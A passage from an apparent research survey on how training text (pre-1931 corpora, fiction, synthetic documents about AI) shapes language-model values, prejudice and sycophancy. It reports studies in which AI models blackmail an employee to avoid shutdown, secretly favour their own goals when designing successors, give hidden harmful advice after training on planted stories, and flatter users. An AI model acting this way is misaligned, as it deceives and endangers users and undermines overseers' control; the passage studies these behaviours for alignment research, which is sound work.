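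### Models trained only on old text

Today's web corpora have nearly the same political leanings, so pretraining a model entirely on old text gives a much stronger contrast than comparing those corpora. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, the open web corpus, with the same architecture and amount of computation.

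Levine and colleagues compared only the pair's abilities, though the two would also be well suited to a test of values. The paper warns that talkie reflects the culture and values of the texts it was trained on and can offend users.

The *Chronologic* benchmark compares talkie with the version trained on the web on something closer to outlook. Many of its questions specify whose answer the model should give, such as that of an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922 about who brought Western education to India. The correct answer comes from that historian's book, and one of the wrong answers comes from a British colonial report. On these questions, talkie gave the correct answer the highest probability 24.9% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the version trained on the web. Old text therefore helped the model predict what particular people of the period would say. The benchmark doesn't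 test whose views the model expresses when the question doesn't specify a speaker.

Yakura and colleagues collected moral verdicts from talkie on Gallup poll questions first asked between 1936 and 1969 and on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study. They wanted to see whether people could predict the model's answers. They sampled answers to each question many times and favoured the position the model took most often, but kept only answers that were short, coherent and possible to guess. The verdicts are therefore useful for that experiment but are not a survey of the model's opinions.

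#### Modern influences on vintage assistants

Turning such a model into an assistant tends to reintroduce modern attitudes. Levine and colleagues began talkie's post-training with etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and other old reference works. They then used Claude to judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it. After this training, an earlier, smaller version answered in lists, much like a modern chatbot. If talkie now gives measured and considerate advice, the reason could be the etiquette manuals or Claude's feedback.

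Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to avoid this problem. They pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model called TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. For post-training, they allowed only answers whose words appeared in a historical source passage, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Modern models still helped write or select some of the examples. Luo and colleagues did not measure the model's values. They point out that later social values could have leaked into the training data, and that this is hard to detect because someone has to prompt the model for particular answers and judge them.

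Their experiments also suggest caution with questionnaires. They took everyday questions from HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation, and rewrote them in old-fashioned prose. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the modern model Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. The wording of a test can therefore affect a model's score even when the subject hardly changes. A personality item in present-day English might misrepresent a model trained on old books, and perhaps to a lesser extent one only given extra training on them.

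#### Prejudice in period models

*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) provides the most careful count of prejudiced output. Kocur trained three small models, the largest with 349 million parameters, on about 3.1 billion words of Polish text published between 1800 and 1918. The models' output strongly reflected the period. When asked when the Berlin Wall fell, the largest model answered 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince.

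When Kocur prompted the models with a period headline about "the Jewish question" in Austrian-ruled Galicia, the two larger models continued in the style of a newspaper column. The middle-sized model produced a hostile stereotype of the Jewish tavern-keeper, and the largest invented contradictory population figures. Because a headline like that invites such material, Kocur also used 2,577 neutral openings from documents that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. The largest model named a group in 320 of its continuations (12.4%). Kocur read 32 of these, chosen at random, and judged three prejudiced.

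Together, those figures suggest that about 1% of neutral prompts led to a prejudiced passage, although the true rate could be several times higher or lower. The study gives no matching count for a modern Polish model, so it is also unclear how much of this is due to the period. Kocur had five current language models judge an earlier set of passages by the same written criterion, and the highest prejudice rate was 6.3 times the lowest. A single automated judge is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether a corpus has made a model more prejudiced.

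Other projects report similar inheritance but measure it less. *TimeCapsule* (2026) examined which words a model trained on nineteenth-century text treats as related. That model associates "progress" with imperial domination, while a modern one associates it with "improvement", "invention" and "machine". *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model trained on Classical Chinese, warns that the model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. Either model may associate ideas as its sources did without favouring those ideas when it has to choose.

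### Period cues in a few examples

A model can take on an old-fashioned persona without training on a large collection of old books. *Weird Generalization* (Betley et al., 2025) reports that models that already had knowledge of the modern world gave the number of US states as 38 after further training on a narrow set of examples with archaic bird names.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for many more such cases. A program proposes small datasets, typically about 150 questions with answers, and trains a model with 1.7 billion parameters on each. A language model then scores how often the trained model shows a chosen behaviour. The search favours datasets that look like ordinary assistant training data and have effects a reader would not expect. It produced 6,575 datasets covering eight behaviours,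 and many of them had the same effect on larger models and models from other developers.

Machine-learning researchers were poor at predicting the effects. Shown 64 of the datasets, they predicted a behaviour correctly in 63% of trials, where guessing would have scored 50%. A leading language model scored 86%. Ye and colleagues chose most of their datasets because they were surprising, so these figures do not show how predictable ordinary data is. But unexpected effects also occur in practice. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 and later found had made the model more dishonest.

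These effects come from training on example answers, which all show how the Assistant speaks. An archaic bird name in such an answer is direct evidence that the Assistant is an old-fashioned speaker, while the same name in a Victorian field guide in the pretraining data is evidence only about the guide's author. The persona selection account therefore predicts a much weaker shift from old books in a pretraining corpus, particularly when they are mixed with a lot of modern text. None of the studies of period text has tested that prediction by adding different amounts of old writing to a modern corpus and then giving every model the same post-training.

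### Separating period from polish

Old text and polished text overlap but are far from identical. Kocur's corpus is mostly newspapers and magazines, with only 0.7% of its tokens from transcribed works of literature, but models trained on it still picked up the prejudices of the time. Novels from the 2010s are as carefully edited as those from the 1950s, yet they led to different portrayals of marriage and housework. In both cases, the outlook followed the period and subject matter of the text, and literary polish was not needed to explain it.

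A filter that selects clean sentences could reject a classic book because of errors in its scanned text, yet keep a dull modern advert. Archives create most historical corpora by running text-recognition software on scanned pages, which introduces many errors. Levine and colleagues show a page from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* on which "Emerald City" has become "Emerald Cit4". In their experiments, models trained on text from conventional recognition software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

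In practice, copyright links literary text with old text. Works enter the public domain in the United States roughly 95 years after publication, which is why Levine and colleagues chose the end of 1930 as talkie's cutoff. A developer who wants more literature without paying for it will therefore mostly add old literature. Of the bestsellers that Madhusudan and colleagues collected, between 3% and 8% of each decade's titles were in Project Gutenberg, compared with 59% to 92% in Books3, a collection of about 200,000 books. Wang and colleagues excluded Books3 for copyright reasons, so their "literary" model was trained on old literature.

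If a preference for literature shifts a model's values, the age of the books is therefore a more plausible cause than their style. Filtering ordinary web pages for style would bring in much less old text, unless the filter's judge rates older prose much higher. To separate the two effects, researchers could collect novels from two periods, divide each group into well-written and badly written books on similar subjects, and train a model on each of the four sets. Comparing the models' answers would show the separate effects of period and style. The copies would have to be equally clean, because differences in scan quality could also affect the answers.

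### Moral dilemmas from classic novels

Literature might also affect a model through the moral situations it contains. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. A language model extracted dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*, and described each as a conflict between two duties. A logic program then checked whether a person could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 of the 185 dilemmas passed.

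The researchers used these dilemmas to train a small assistant model, Gemma-4 4B, with reinforcement learning. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical position, such as utilitarianism or care ethics. The same model then chose the better argument in each pair, judging every pair in both orders. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training made the model more likely to write arguments like the winners. For comparison, the researchers repeated the process with dilemmas that a language model had invented without a literary source.

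Training on the literary dilemmas made the model's tone more prescriptive. Its use of "must" and "should" rose by about one standard deviation, and it used words such as "because" and "even if" less often. Training on the invented dilemmas increased "must" and "should" by almost exactly the same amount and reproduced 69% of the significant changes in style, typically at 92% of their original size. The judge's preferences explain the pattern better than the novels do, since the judge favoured "must" and "should" above every other feature, and most features that it reliably rewarded or penalised changed in the matching direction.

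Training on literary dilemmas rather than invented ones reliably changed only how direct the model was. Before training, 25.5% of its replies to posts asking for advice were hedged or indirect. That fell to 6.2% after training on the literary dilemmas and to about 11.8% after training on the invented ones.

The effect on sycophancy is less clear. The model was given posts about personal conflicts, each told from both sides, and it sided with the narrator both times in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% after training on the literary dilemmas. A version trained on invented dilemmas did so 4.6 points more often than the literary version. A third version, which used the literary dilemmas and changed only how the training treated the model's hidden reasoning, was also 3.7 points more sycophantic than the first literary version. The researchers trained each version only once, so they don't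 credit the difference between the literary and invented dilemmas to literature.

The model sounded more confident but did not show better judgment. When the researchers reversed the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas, it changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But it accepted a user's framing of a problem slightly more often, in 7.5% of posts, up from 5.2%, and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Someone relying on a short personality or values test might mistake the model's firmness for stronger principles.

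In this experiment the novels only supplied situations to argue about. The model trained on its own arguments, not on Victor Hugo's prose, so the results don't show what pretraining on the novels would do. They are relevant to the judges that developers use to score text. With the judge used here, literary and invented dilemmas led to much the same style of argument. A language model that selects pretraining documents could likewise favour one tone across many kinds of source, although it can only choose among texts that people have already written.

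## How characters in stories shape the assistant

*Story Imprinting* tests whether training models on complete stories, not just on dilemmas taken from novels, leads the Assistant to take on the characters' traits.

Each story is a scene of about 500 to 1,000 words in which one person asks another for help. The researchers had a language model write the dialogue, then add narration around it in a separate step, so they could change the narration while keeping every spoken line the same. All the characters are human, and there is little plot.

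In most of the experiments, each training example pairs a user's request for a story with a story as the Assistant's reply. The request never mentions the trait under study. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on these examples, then tested them in ordinary conversations on other subjects, with no request for a story. If the models had learned only how to write such stories, their behaviour towards users would have stayed the same.

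### Helpers who turn harmful

One experiment used 6,000 stories about a knowledgeable helper. In some of them, the other person suddenly becomes insulting, and the helper stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. For the test, another model played a user who wanted advice on topics that never came up in the stories, such as insulin doses or a tripping circuit breaker.

After training on 6,000 stories, 100 of which had a harmful helper, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. When all the helpers in the stories were harmless, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

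Some of those cases may be closer to sycophancy than to sabotage, since a model can drop its safe advice to placate an angry user. The researchers therefore ran a stricter test in which the insult has nothing to do with the advice. For example, a user who has mentioned an eight-month-old son asks whether to stir banana or honey into the baby's oatmeal (honey can give infants botulism).

In this test, GPT-4.1 almost never recommended the unsafe option after training on 100 stories about harmful helpers. After training on 2,000, it did so between 8% and 64% of the time, depending on the question. Kimi K2.6 was easier to influence, giving unsafe advice 3% to 22% of the time after training on 100 such stories. However, a version of Kimi trained only on stories about harmless helpers also gave unsafe advice 13% of the time on one question. The evidence that the stories influence the assistant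 is strong when a third of them show the trait, but less certain when fewer than 2% do.

### Preferences that no character states

The Assistant can also pick up a character's attitude from narration alone. The researchers wrote 4,000 stories in which a helper either works on a spreadsheet or comforts someone in distress. The helper always gives good advice and never mentions liking or disliking the task, but the narration hints at how the helper feels. In one story, Mai's fingers find the keyboard before she has looked away from her colleague. In another, Reese stops typing "as though the mention of ranges had turned the air viscous". Two language models checked the stories, and the researchers discarded any in which either model found an openly stated preference.

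They then asked Kimi K2.6 whether it would prefer a task with spreadsheets or one giving emotional support. It chose spreadsheets 66% of the time after stories in which the helper seemed to enjoy them, 16% after stories in which the helper seemed to dislike them, and 43% after stories with neutral narration. The preference also spread to tasks that none of the stories contained. The model given the stories about enjoying spreadsheets chose logic puzzles over recommending comforting books and films 61% of the time, compared with 32% for the other model. The experiment gave similar results with Latin and botany.

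This matters for literary text because novelists often reveal what people feel through gestures and similes. A model trained on a lot of fiction might absorb attitudes that a search for explicit opinions would miss. But the experiment doesn't show that better-written prose transmits these attitudes more effectively, since the same model wrote the narration for all three sets. It also measured only which task the model said it preferred, not whether it did worse work on the other one.

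### Which characters have the most influence

Fiction is full of characters with conflicting traits, so the researchers tested which ones the Assistant resembles. When told not to do something, the helpful characters they created start mentioning bees, while the dismissive ones start mentioning crows. These habits are useful in an experiment because a model is very unlikely to learn them elsewhere.

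Each model trained on 4,000 stories about each kind of character, half of which included the habit. The researchers also trained models with the bees and crows swapped, in case one animal was easier to learn. On average, Kimi K2.6 adopted the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The researchers call this the affinity effect, because the Assistant takes more from characters who resemble it. The gap was smallest when the other character was a polite person asking for help, where the model adopted the helper's habit about 30% of the time and the help-seeker's about 20%.

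The model had learned both habits. When the researchers instructed it to act dismissively, it mostly showed the dismissive character's habit instead. They found a similar pattern after training a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, on the stories as plain documents rather than as the Assistant's replies. Guided by sample dialogues, this model could play either a helpful assistant or a bored friend called Fred, and Fred adopted more habits from the dismissive and sarcastic characters. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the Assistant having told the stories.

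These results are hard to explain with the persona selection account. The stories are about other people, so they offer no direct evidence of who the Assistant is, and a compulsion to discuss bees doesn't belong to any familiar type of person. The researchers suggest that a model treats situations as similar when they put it in similar internal states. If a polite adviser in a story and the Assistant in a chat put the model in similar states, the Assistant becomes more likely to do what the adviser does next.

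Counting the villains in a body of fiction may be a poor way to predict its effect on a model. A courteous, learned doctor who lies to patients when they annoy him might affect the Assistant more than an openly cruel one. In preliminary experiments, stories about AI characters did not have significantly more influence than stories about humans, so ordinary novels could matter as much as science fiction.

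The effect may be smaller in real pretraining. Simple habits persisted when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary chat data. But when they mixed the two-character stories with text like that used in pretraining, the base model adopted the habits much less often. A novel in a pretraining corpus is mixed with far more text than that, and its characters rarely repeat one habit thousands of times.

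### Characters from elite universities

The researchers also used the affinity effect to find out what kind of person the Assistant resembles. They wrote stories that left the name of the helper's university blank, then filled in either an elite university, such as Yale or Cambridge, or a less prestigious one, such as Wichita State. The name appeared on a sweatshirt, a mug or a diploma but played no part in the conversation. When the other person said they were confused, helpers from one group of universities began mentioning otters and those from the other group began mentioning octopuses.

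GPT-4.1 adopted the elite helpers' habit in 49.6% of conversations and the others' habit in 21.7%. Kimi K2.6 showed a similar gap (44.7% against 13.0%), but it nearly vanished (26.5% against 23.3%) when the researchers made larger adjustments to the model at each training step.

The same method can shift moral priorities. In another 6,000 stories, one character argues for putting either the safeguarding of future generations or the needs of people alive today first. The researchers assigned elite universities to characters on one side, to those on the other, or at random. They asked the models 16 open questions about moral priorities and had them choose between pairs of invented charities, such as one that watches for new pathogens and one that distributes malaria nets.

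| Position of the elite characters | GPT-4.1, open questions | GPT-4.1, charities | Kimi K2.6, open questions | Kimi K2.6, charities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future generations first | 54.8 | 71.8 | 84.2 | 81.8 |
| People alive today first | 21.1 | 44.8 | 61.8 | 68.5 |
| Assigned at random | 27.5 | 69.2 | 61.3 | 63.4 |
| No training on stories | 25.2 | 16.3 | 23.3 | 13.1 |

The figures are percentages in favour of the future. On both tests, both models favoured the future more when the elite characters did. But on three of the four measures, reading the debate with universities assigned at random moved the models further than switching the universities did. GPT-4.1's support for the future-focused charities rose from 16.3% to 69.2%, although both sides had equal numbers of stories and equally prestigious advocates. The subject of the characters' debate could therefore matter more than their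 universities.

It is unclear why elite characters have more influence. One possible reason is that the Assistant, as an expert on many subjects, resembles graduates of elite universities. When the researchers asked ChatGPT where it would have gone to university, it often answered "MIT". Deference to prestigious sources seems a less likely reason, because in earlier work the researchers cite, a source's credibility hardly affected whether a model came to believe a claim.

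#### Prestigious people and prestigious prose

Developers who choose text for its prestige may select more stories about high-status people. Biographies and established newspapers probably mention Yale more often than forum posts do. Quality filters already tend to favour student newspapers from wealthier and better educated areas. If the Assistant draws more on elite characters than on others, their influence on it could exceed their share of the text.

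Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found something similar in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, when they wrote documents to make a model more compassionate towards animals. They report that appeals to the authority of trusted institutions were especially effective, but give no figures for this.

However, the university experiments marked status with objects rather than prose style. The elite and non-elite versions of each story were identical except for the university's name, so a filter for style would be unlikely to favor either. Selecting for good prose could also remove a clumsy campus romance set at Harvard, which would contain the status marker, and keep a beautifully written novel about farm workers, which might not. The objects also appeared about five times in each story, which the researchers describe as very unnatural.

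### What models read about AI

Some pretraining text is about AI systems like the Assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* examined whether descriptions of AI behaviour affect how a model behaves as an AI. Its models had 6.9 billion parameters and were pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained on 50 billion tokens.

The researchers tested this with 4,174 questions in which an AI must choose between two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own goals. The researchers call an answer misaligned if the AI deceives people, seeks power or otherwise works against what its developers intend.

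For each of 2,671 questions, the researchers generated thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations, including news reports, research papers, science fiction and film summaries. The AIs behave well in one set of documents and badly in the other. Each set made up about 1% of the training tokens of the model that used it. The remaining 1,503 questions had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover. For another model, the researchers used a list of banned terms to remove most discussion of AI from the training text, including science fiction about hostile machines. This filtering affected 9.3% of the pretraining text.

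| Training text | Base model | Base model, questions without matching documents | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Discussion removed and well-behaved AIs added | 4 | 4 | 7 |

Adding documents about well-behaved AIs cut the base model's rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. The effect was almost as large on questions that had no matching documents. Filtering also helped on its own, but once those documents were added, it lowered the rate by only 5 more percentage points.

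The last column shows the models after identical post-training, when the researchers told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The gap between the unfiltered model and the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs shrank from 36 points to 25. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs behaved better than the unfiltered one, possibly because early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target. But when the researchers added the same kind of documents only late in training, the misaligned rate after post-training was over 42%.

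These effects are large, but the test is well suited to showing them because the documents describe AIs in the same sort of dilemma as the questions, and every question offers only two choices. The researchers also trained each version only once. On the Big Five personality test, the base models hardly differed. The added text seems to have taught the models how an AI acts when much is at stake, without changing their general temperament.

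### Fiction about good AIs

The same researchers tried to get this result with fiction. They rewrote public-domain stories to include a kind AI. In one, Huckleberry Finn gains a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. They also wrote nearly 29,000 new stories about a virtuous being identified by a special marker instead of a name. They added each collection to the midtraining of a model that had trained on filtered text.

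Both did much worse than the documents written for the test questions. The researchers point out that many of the words in a story describe plot, scenery and other characters. A model of this size may also be unable to apply a lesson from a story about a raft on the Mississippi to a decision about its own successor. Classic novels are a literary starting point, but the experiment didn't test the original novels, so it can't show what their prose contributed.

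Anthropic had more success with fiction. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in tests. In one test, an AI reading a company's email learns that the employee who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Earlier Claude models sometimes tried to blackmail the employee.

The researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs that live up to it. Training on a large set of this material cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, adding about 12,000 stories to the existing documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. None of these stories was written to target blackmail, and many describe ordinary difficult conversations in which the AI sets boundaries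 or copes with self-criticism. Gains from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The stories narrate the AI's thoughts as well as its actions. Kutasov and colleagues had reason to expect this to help, based on experiments with example answers. Training on answers in which the Assistant turned down a chance to misbehave lowered the misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Novels often give their characters' reasons too, though not always admirable ones. The researchers are unsure which features of their stories matter, and they say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

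#### Where the blackmail came from

Anthropic also has a theory about why Claude resorted to blackmail. Claude's safety training at the time consisted mostly of chat, with almost no examples of an AI using tools such as email. According to this theory, Claude treated the unfamiliar prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. Kutasov and colleagues think it "most likely" learned this from science fiction.

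They have some evidence that the model was falling back on pretraining. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training were tied to the name. Reinforcement learning also reduced misconduct, which counts against the idea that Anthropic's training had rewarded it. But they didn't test which pretraining text the behaviour came from. Good stories could counteract an expectation even if it came from news reports, safety research or thrillers about human blackmailers.

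*Alignment Pretraining* partly supports this, since removing discussion of AI lowered misalignment. But its filter removed news and research as well as fiction, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of science fiction. The source of misalignment may not even be text about AI. *Story Imprinting* cites an earlier study that looked for the training documents that most influenced a model's statement that it did not want to be shut down, and one of them was about a human struggling to survive in the desert.

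### Comments in the Assistant's own voice

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes an attempt to write the Assistant's character directly into ordinary pretraining text. The researchers wrote their own constitution and had a language model comment on about 10% of the documents based on it. Each comment is in the first person, is about 53 tokens long, and appears partway through the document after a marker that later introduces the Assistant's replies in post-training. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half harmless. The comments made up only about 0.55% of the training tokens.

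The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. One trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another only during midtraining. The models then went through identical post-training, and the researchers gave them moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and can either report them or hide them so that patients keep access to the drug.

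The model that read the comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values. The models that read them only in midtraining or not at all ranked learning and creativity highest. Early comments also reduced misaligned choices by 18 percentage points compared with ordinary pretraining, while late comments did not reduce them. In smaller models trained on a fifth as much text, early comments reduced misaligned choices by only about 2 points, so small experiments could miss effects of this kind.

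The effect of the comments depended on who was speaking. In the smaller models, third-person comments and plain summaries did almost nothing to help the model follow the constitution. The gains on moral dilemmas also depended on post-training with answers in the same reflective style. With ordinary example answers, most of those gains disappeared, so the Assistant didn't necessarily adopt the values in the base model.

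Brazilek and Tidmarsh likewise got better results when they tied a value to the Assistant. They trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,400 documents in favour of animal welfare. One set said that helpful and honest AI systems naturally care about animals, and the other didn't mention AI. The documents about AI made the model noticeably more compassionate.

In a related experiment by Brazilek and Tidmarsh, a model trained on documents scored 77% for compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on example questions and answers on the same theme. The documents contained far more text, which may explain part of the gap. After 5,000 examples of ordinary post-training, the two models scored 52.2% and 51.7%. *Alignment Pretraining* found much more lasting effects. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the order of training explains the difference, because in this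 comparison they started from a model that had already been through post-training.

The studies' results also differ on timing. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding documents in a short final stage left 15% of answers misaligned after post-training, only slightly more than the 13% from adding them throughout. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, comments added late had no effect on value priorities. One possible reason is that the documents closely matched the test questions, whereas the comments had to change how a model weighs values in unfamiliar cases. If models need longer exposure to learn broad values, the text in the main pretraining run matters more for character than the results from late additions would suggest.

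### Removing text and adding it

Most of the large effects described here come from adding text, whereas a quality filter removes it. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, a model trained without the harmful documents, which made up 5.5% of the tokens, still ranked learning and creativity first, like the unfiltered model. Adding comments that amounted to a tenth as much text changed the ranking.

*Alignment Pretraining* suggests a reason for the difference. Many of its documents show an AI considering a harmful option and deciding against it. A model that has read almost nothing about AI has never seen that decision, so it may not know what the harmful option would involve. The paper's personality tests fit this explanation. When the base models were told to answer as an AI, the filtered model's scores were closer to random guessing than the unfiltered model's. Removing the text about AI seems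 to have made the model's idea of what an AI is like vaguer rather than better.

The fraction of pages a filter keeps also limits its effect. A filter that keeps a tenth of the pages can make any kind of page at most ten times as common. Suppose that stories about wise, honest advisers make up 0.01% of a corpus. Even if the filter keeps all of them, their share rises only to 0.1%, a tenth of the share that the *Alignment Pretraining* documents had. A developer can raise the share further by repeating the pages the filter scores highest, as the Allen Institute does, or by writing more such stories.

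Removing text can have a sizable effect: taking out discussion of AI lowered misalignment by 14 points. But that filter targeted the subject of the test. A filter for literary quality would affect text about AI only by accident, and it's hard to guess whether that would raise or lower misalignment. The filter might remove crude posts about killer robots, or keep well-written novels about them.

### Whether good writing makes a difference

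These experiments all change who acts in a text, what they do or whose voice comments on it, and none compares well-written and badly written versions of the same material. Language models also wrote nearly all of the added text, and several of the studies fine-tuned finished models instead of pretraining new ones.

*Story Imprinting* has one test that comes close, though it varied the amount of description rather than its quality. It used two versions of the university stories with the same dialogues, one with a full paragraph of narration between every two lines and one with much less. Adding narration increased the advantage of elite characters from 22 to 28 points when the animals were otters and octopuses, but reduced it from 25 to 3 points for dolphins and elephants and from 14 to 6 points for bees and crows. The versions with more narration also mentioned the university more often,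 which should have strengthened the effect. These results give no reason to think that more description makes characters more influential.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh had three language models write documents about animal welfare from the same template, then trained a separate model on each set. The model trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's documents scored 46.7% on compassion, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast's. The writing may explain the difference, but so may the examples and arguments in each set. The researchers also trained only once on each set.

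Their documents are also far from literary. They repeated stock phrases such as "welfare considerations" and "optimal outcomes" in many contexts so that the model would form a strong association. The documents would probably score poorly under a filter for beautiful prose, yet they changed the model's answers.

Anthropic stresses the quality of its training data, but by quality it doesn't mean style. When it generates example advice on ethical problems, Claude revises each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misconduct rate rose from about 1% to 19%. The revision improves an answer's reasoning and values, which a filter that scores only style could miss.

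The *Story Imprinting* method could test style more directly. Researchers could take one set of dialogues between equally helpful characters and write elegant narration for those who mention bees and clumsy narration for those who mention crows. They would train a model on these stories, then swap the animals and train again. If the Assistant consistently picked up the habits of the elegantly described characters, polished writing would have an influence apart from the characters' helpfulness.

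## Sycophancy and where in training it arises

The choice of pretraining text can affect sycophancy only if it depends partly on pretraining. But for several years most researchers attributed sycophancy to preference training, the part of post-training that uses preferences between answers.

### Preference training as the older explanation

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument when the user claimed to like it. They also went along with users who credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, even though the assistants could name the right one when asked. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answer.

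To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic preference dataset for 23 features, then used the features to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed an answer's chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

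*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* also tested whether a preference model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, would favor a persuasive falsehood over the truth. For each of 266 misconceptions, the researchers wrote a short, correct reply, generated up to 4,096 sycophantic replies, and kept the sycophantic reply that scored best. Claude 2's preference model scored the sycophantic reply above the short correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still favored the falsehood 45% of the time. The short corrections were less informative as well as less polished, so the 95% figure doesn't measure the effect of style alone.

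Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues thought pretraining and later training on example answers had probably contributed too.

An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, seemed to confirm that training on human approval contributes to sycophancy. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because users found it fawning. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company blamed too much training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions.

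Newer evidence suggests that people prefer agreeable answers less strongly than this history implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) compared preferred and rejected answers in three collections of human choices. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on people in five countries. The gap was often largest when the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, so whether preference data rewards flattery can depend on whom a developer asks.

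### The dispute over base models

There was also early evidence against the older explanation. In 2022 Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that large base models already agreed with the opinions in a user's biography. Larger models agreed more often, and reinforcement learning hardly changed the rate. The researchers suggested the models had learned to do this from online discussions between like-minded people.

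The blogger nostalgebraist found the result startling, because there is little reason for a base model to predict that an unknown assistant will share the user's views. In *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), he repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's models. A neutral model would agree with the user 50% of the time. The base model davinci agreed 53.7% of the time and the newer davinci-002 53.5%. An OpenAI employee reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. Two of OpenAI's instruction-trained models were clearly sycophantic.

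Perez asked whether the two analyses had used different statistics, but the results barely changed when nostalgebraist switched to Anthropic's. Matching the end of Anthropic's prompt moved the scores by only a few points. One commenter guessed that a base model's sycophancy depends on its training text, since people on some websites mostly agree and on others mostly argue. If so, the choice of websites could affect it. Outsiders couldn't check this because neither company had published its training data.

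### Scores at each stage of training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* avoids this problem by using open models whose developers released checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. It covers SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) from Hugging Face, Olmo 3 (7 billion) from the Allen Institute, and Tülu 3 (8 billion), which the institute built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base model.

The study measured three kinds of sycophancy:

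- **Yielding to rebuttals.** The model answers a maths or medical question. If it is right, a rebuttal argues for a wrong answer, sometimes with an invented citation. The score is how often the model's answer becomes wrong.
- **Agreeing with opinions.** These are the biography items by Perez and colleagues, with 50% as the neutral score.
- **Social flattery.** The model responds to requests for advice, to statements that rest on doubtful assumptions, and to posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A judge model checks whether it validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's premise.

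| Measure | Model | Base | After example answers | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttals | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
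| Social flattery | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social flattery | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
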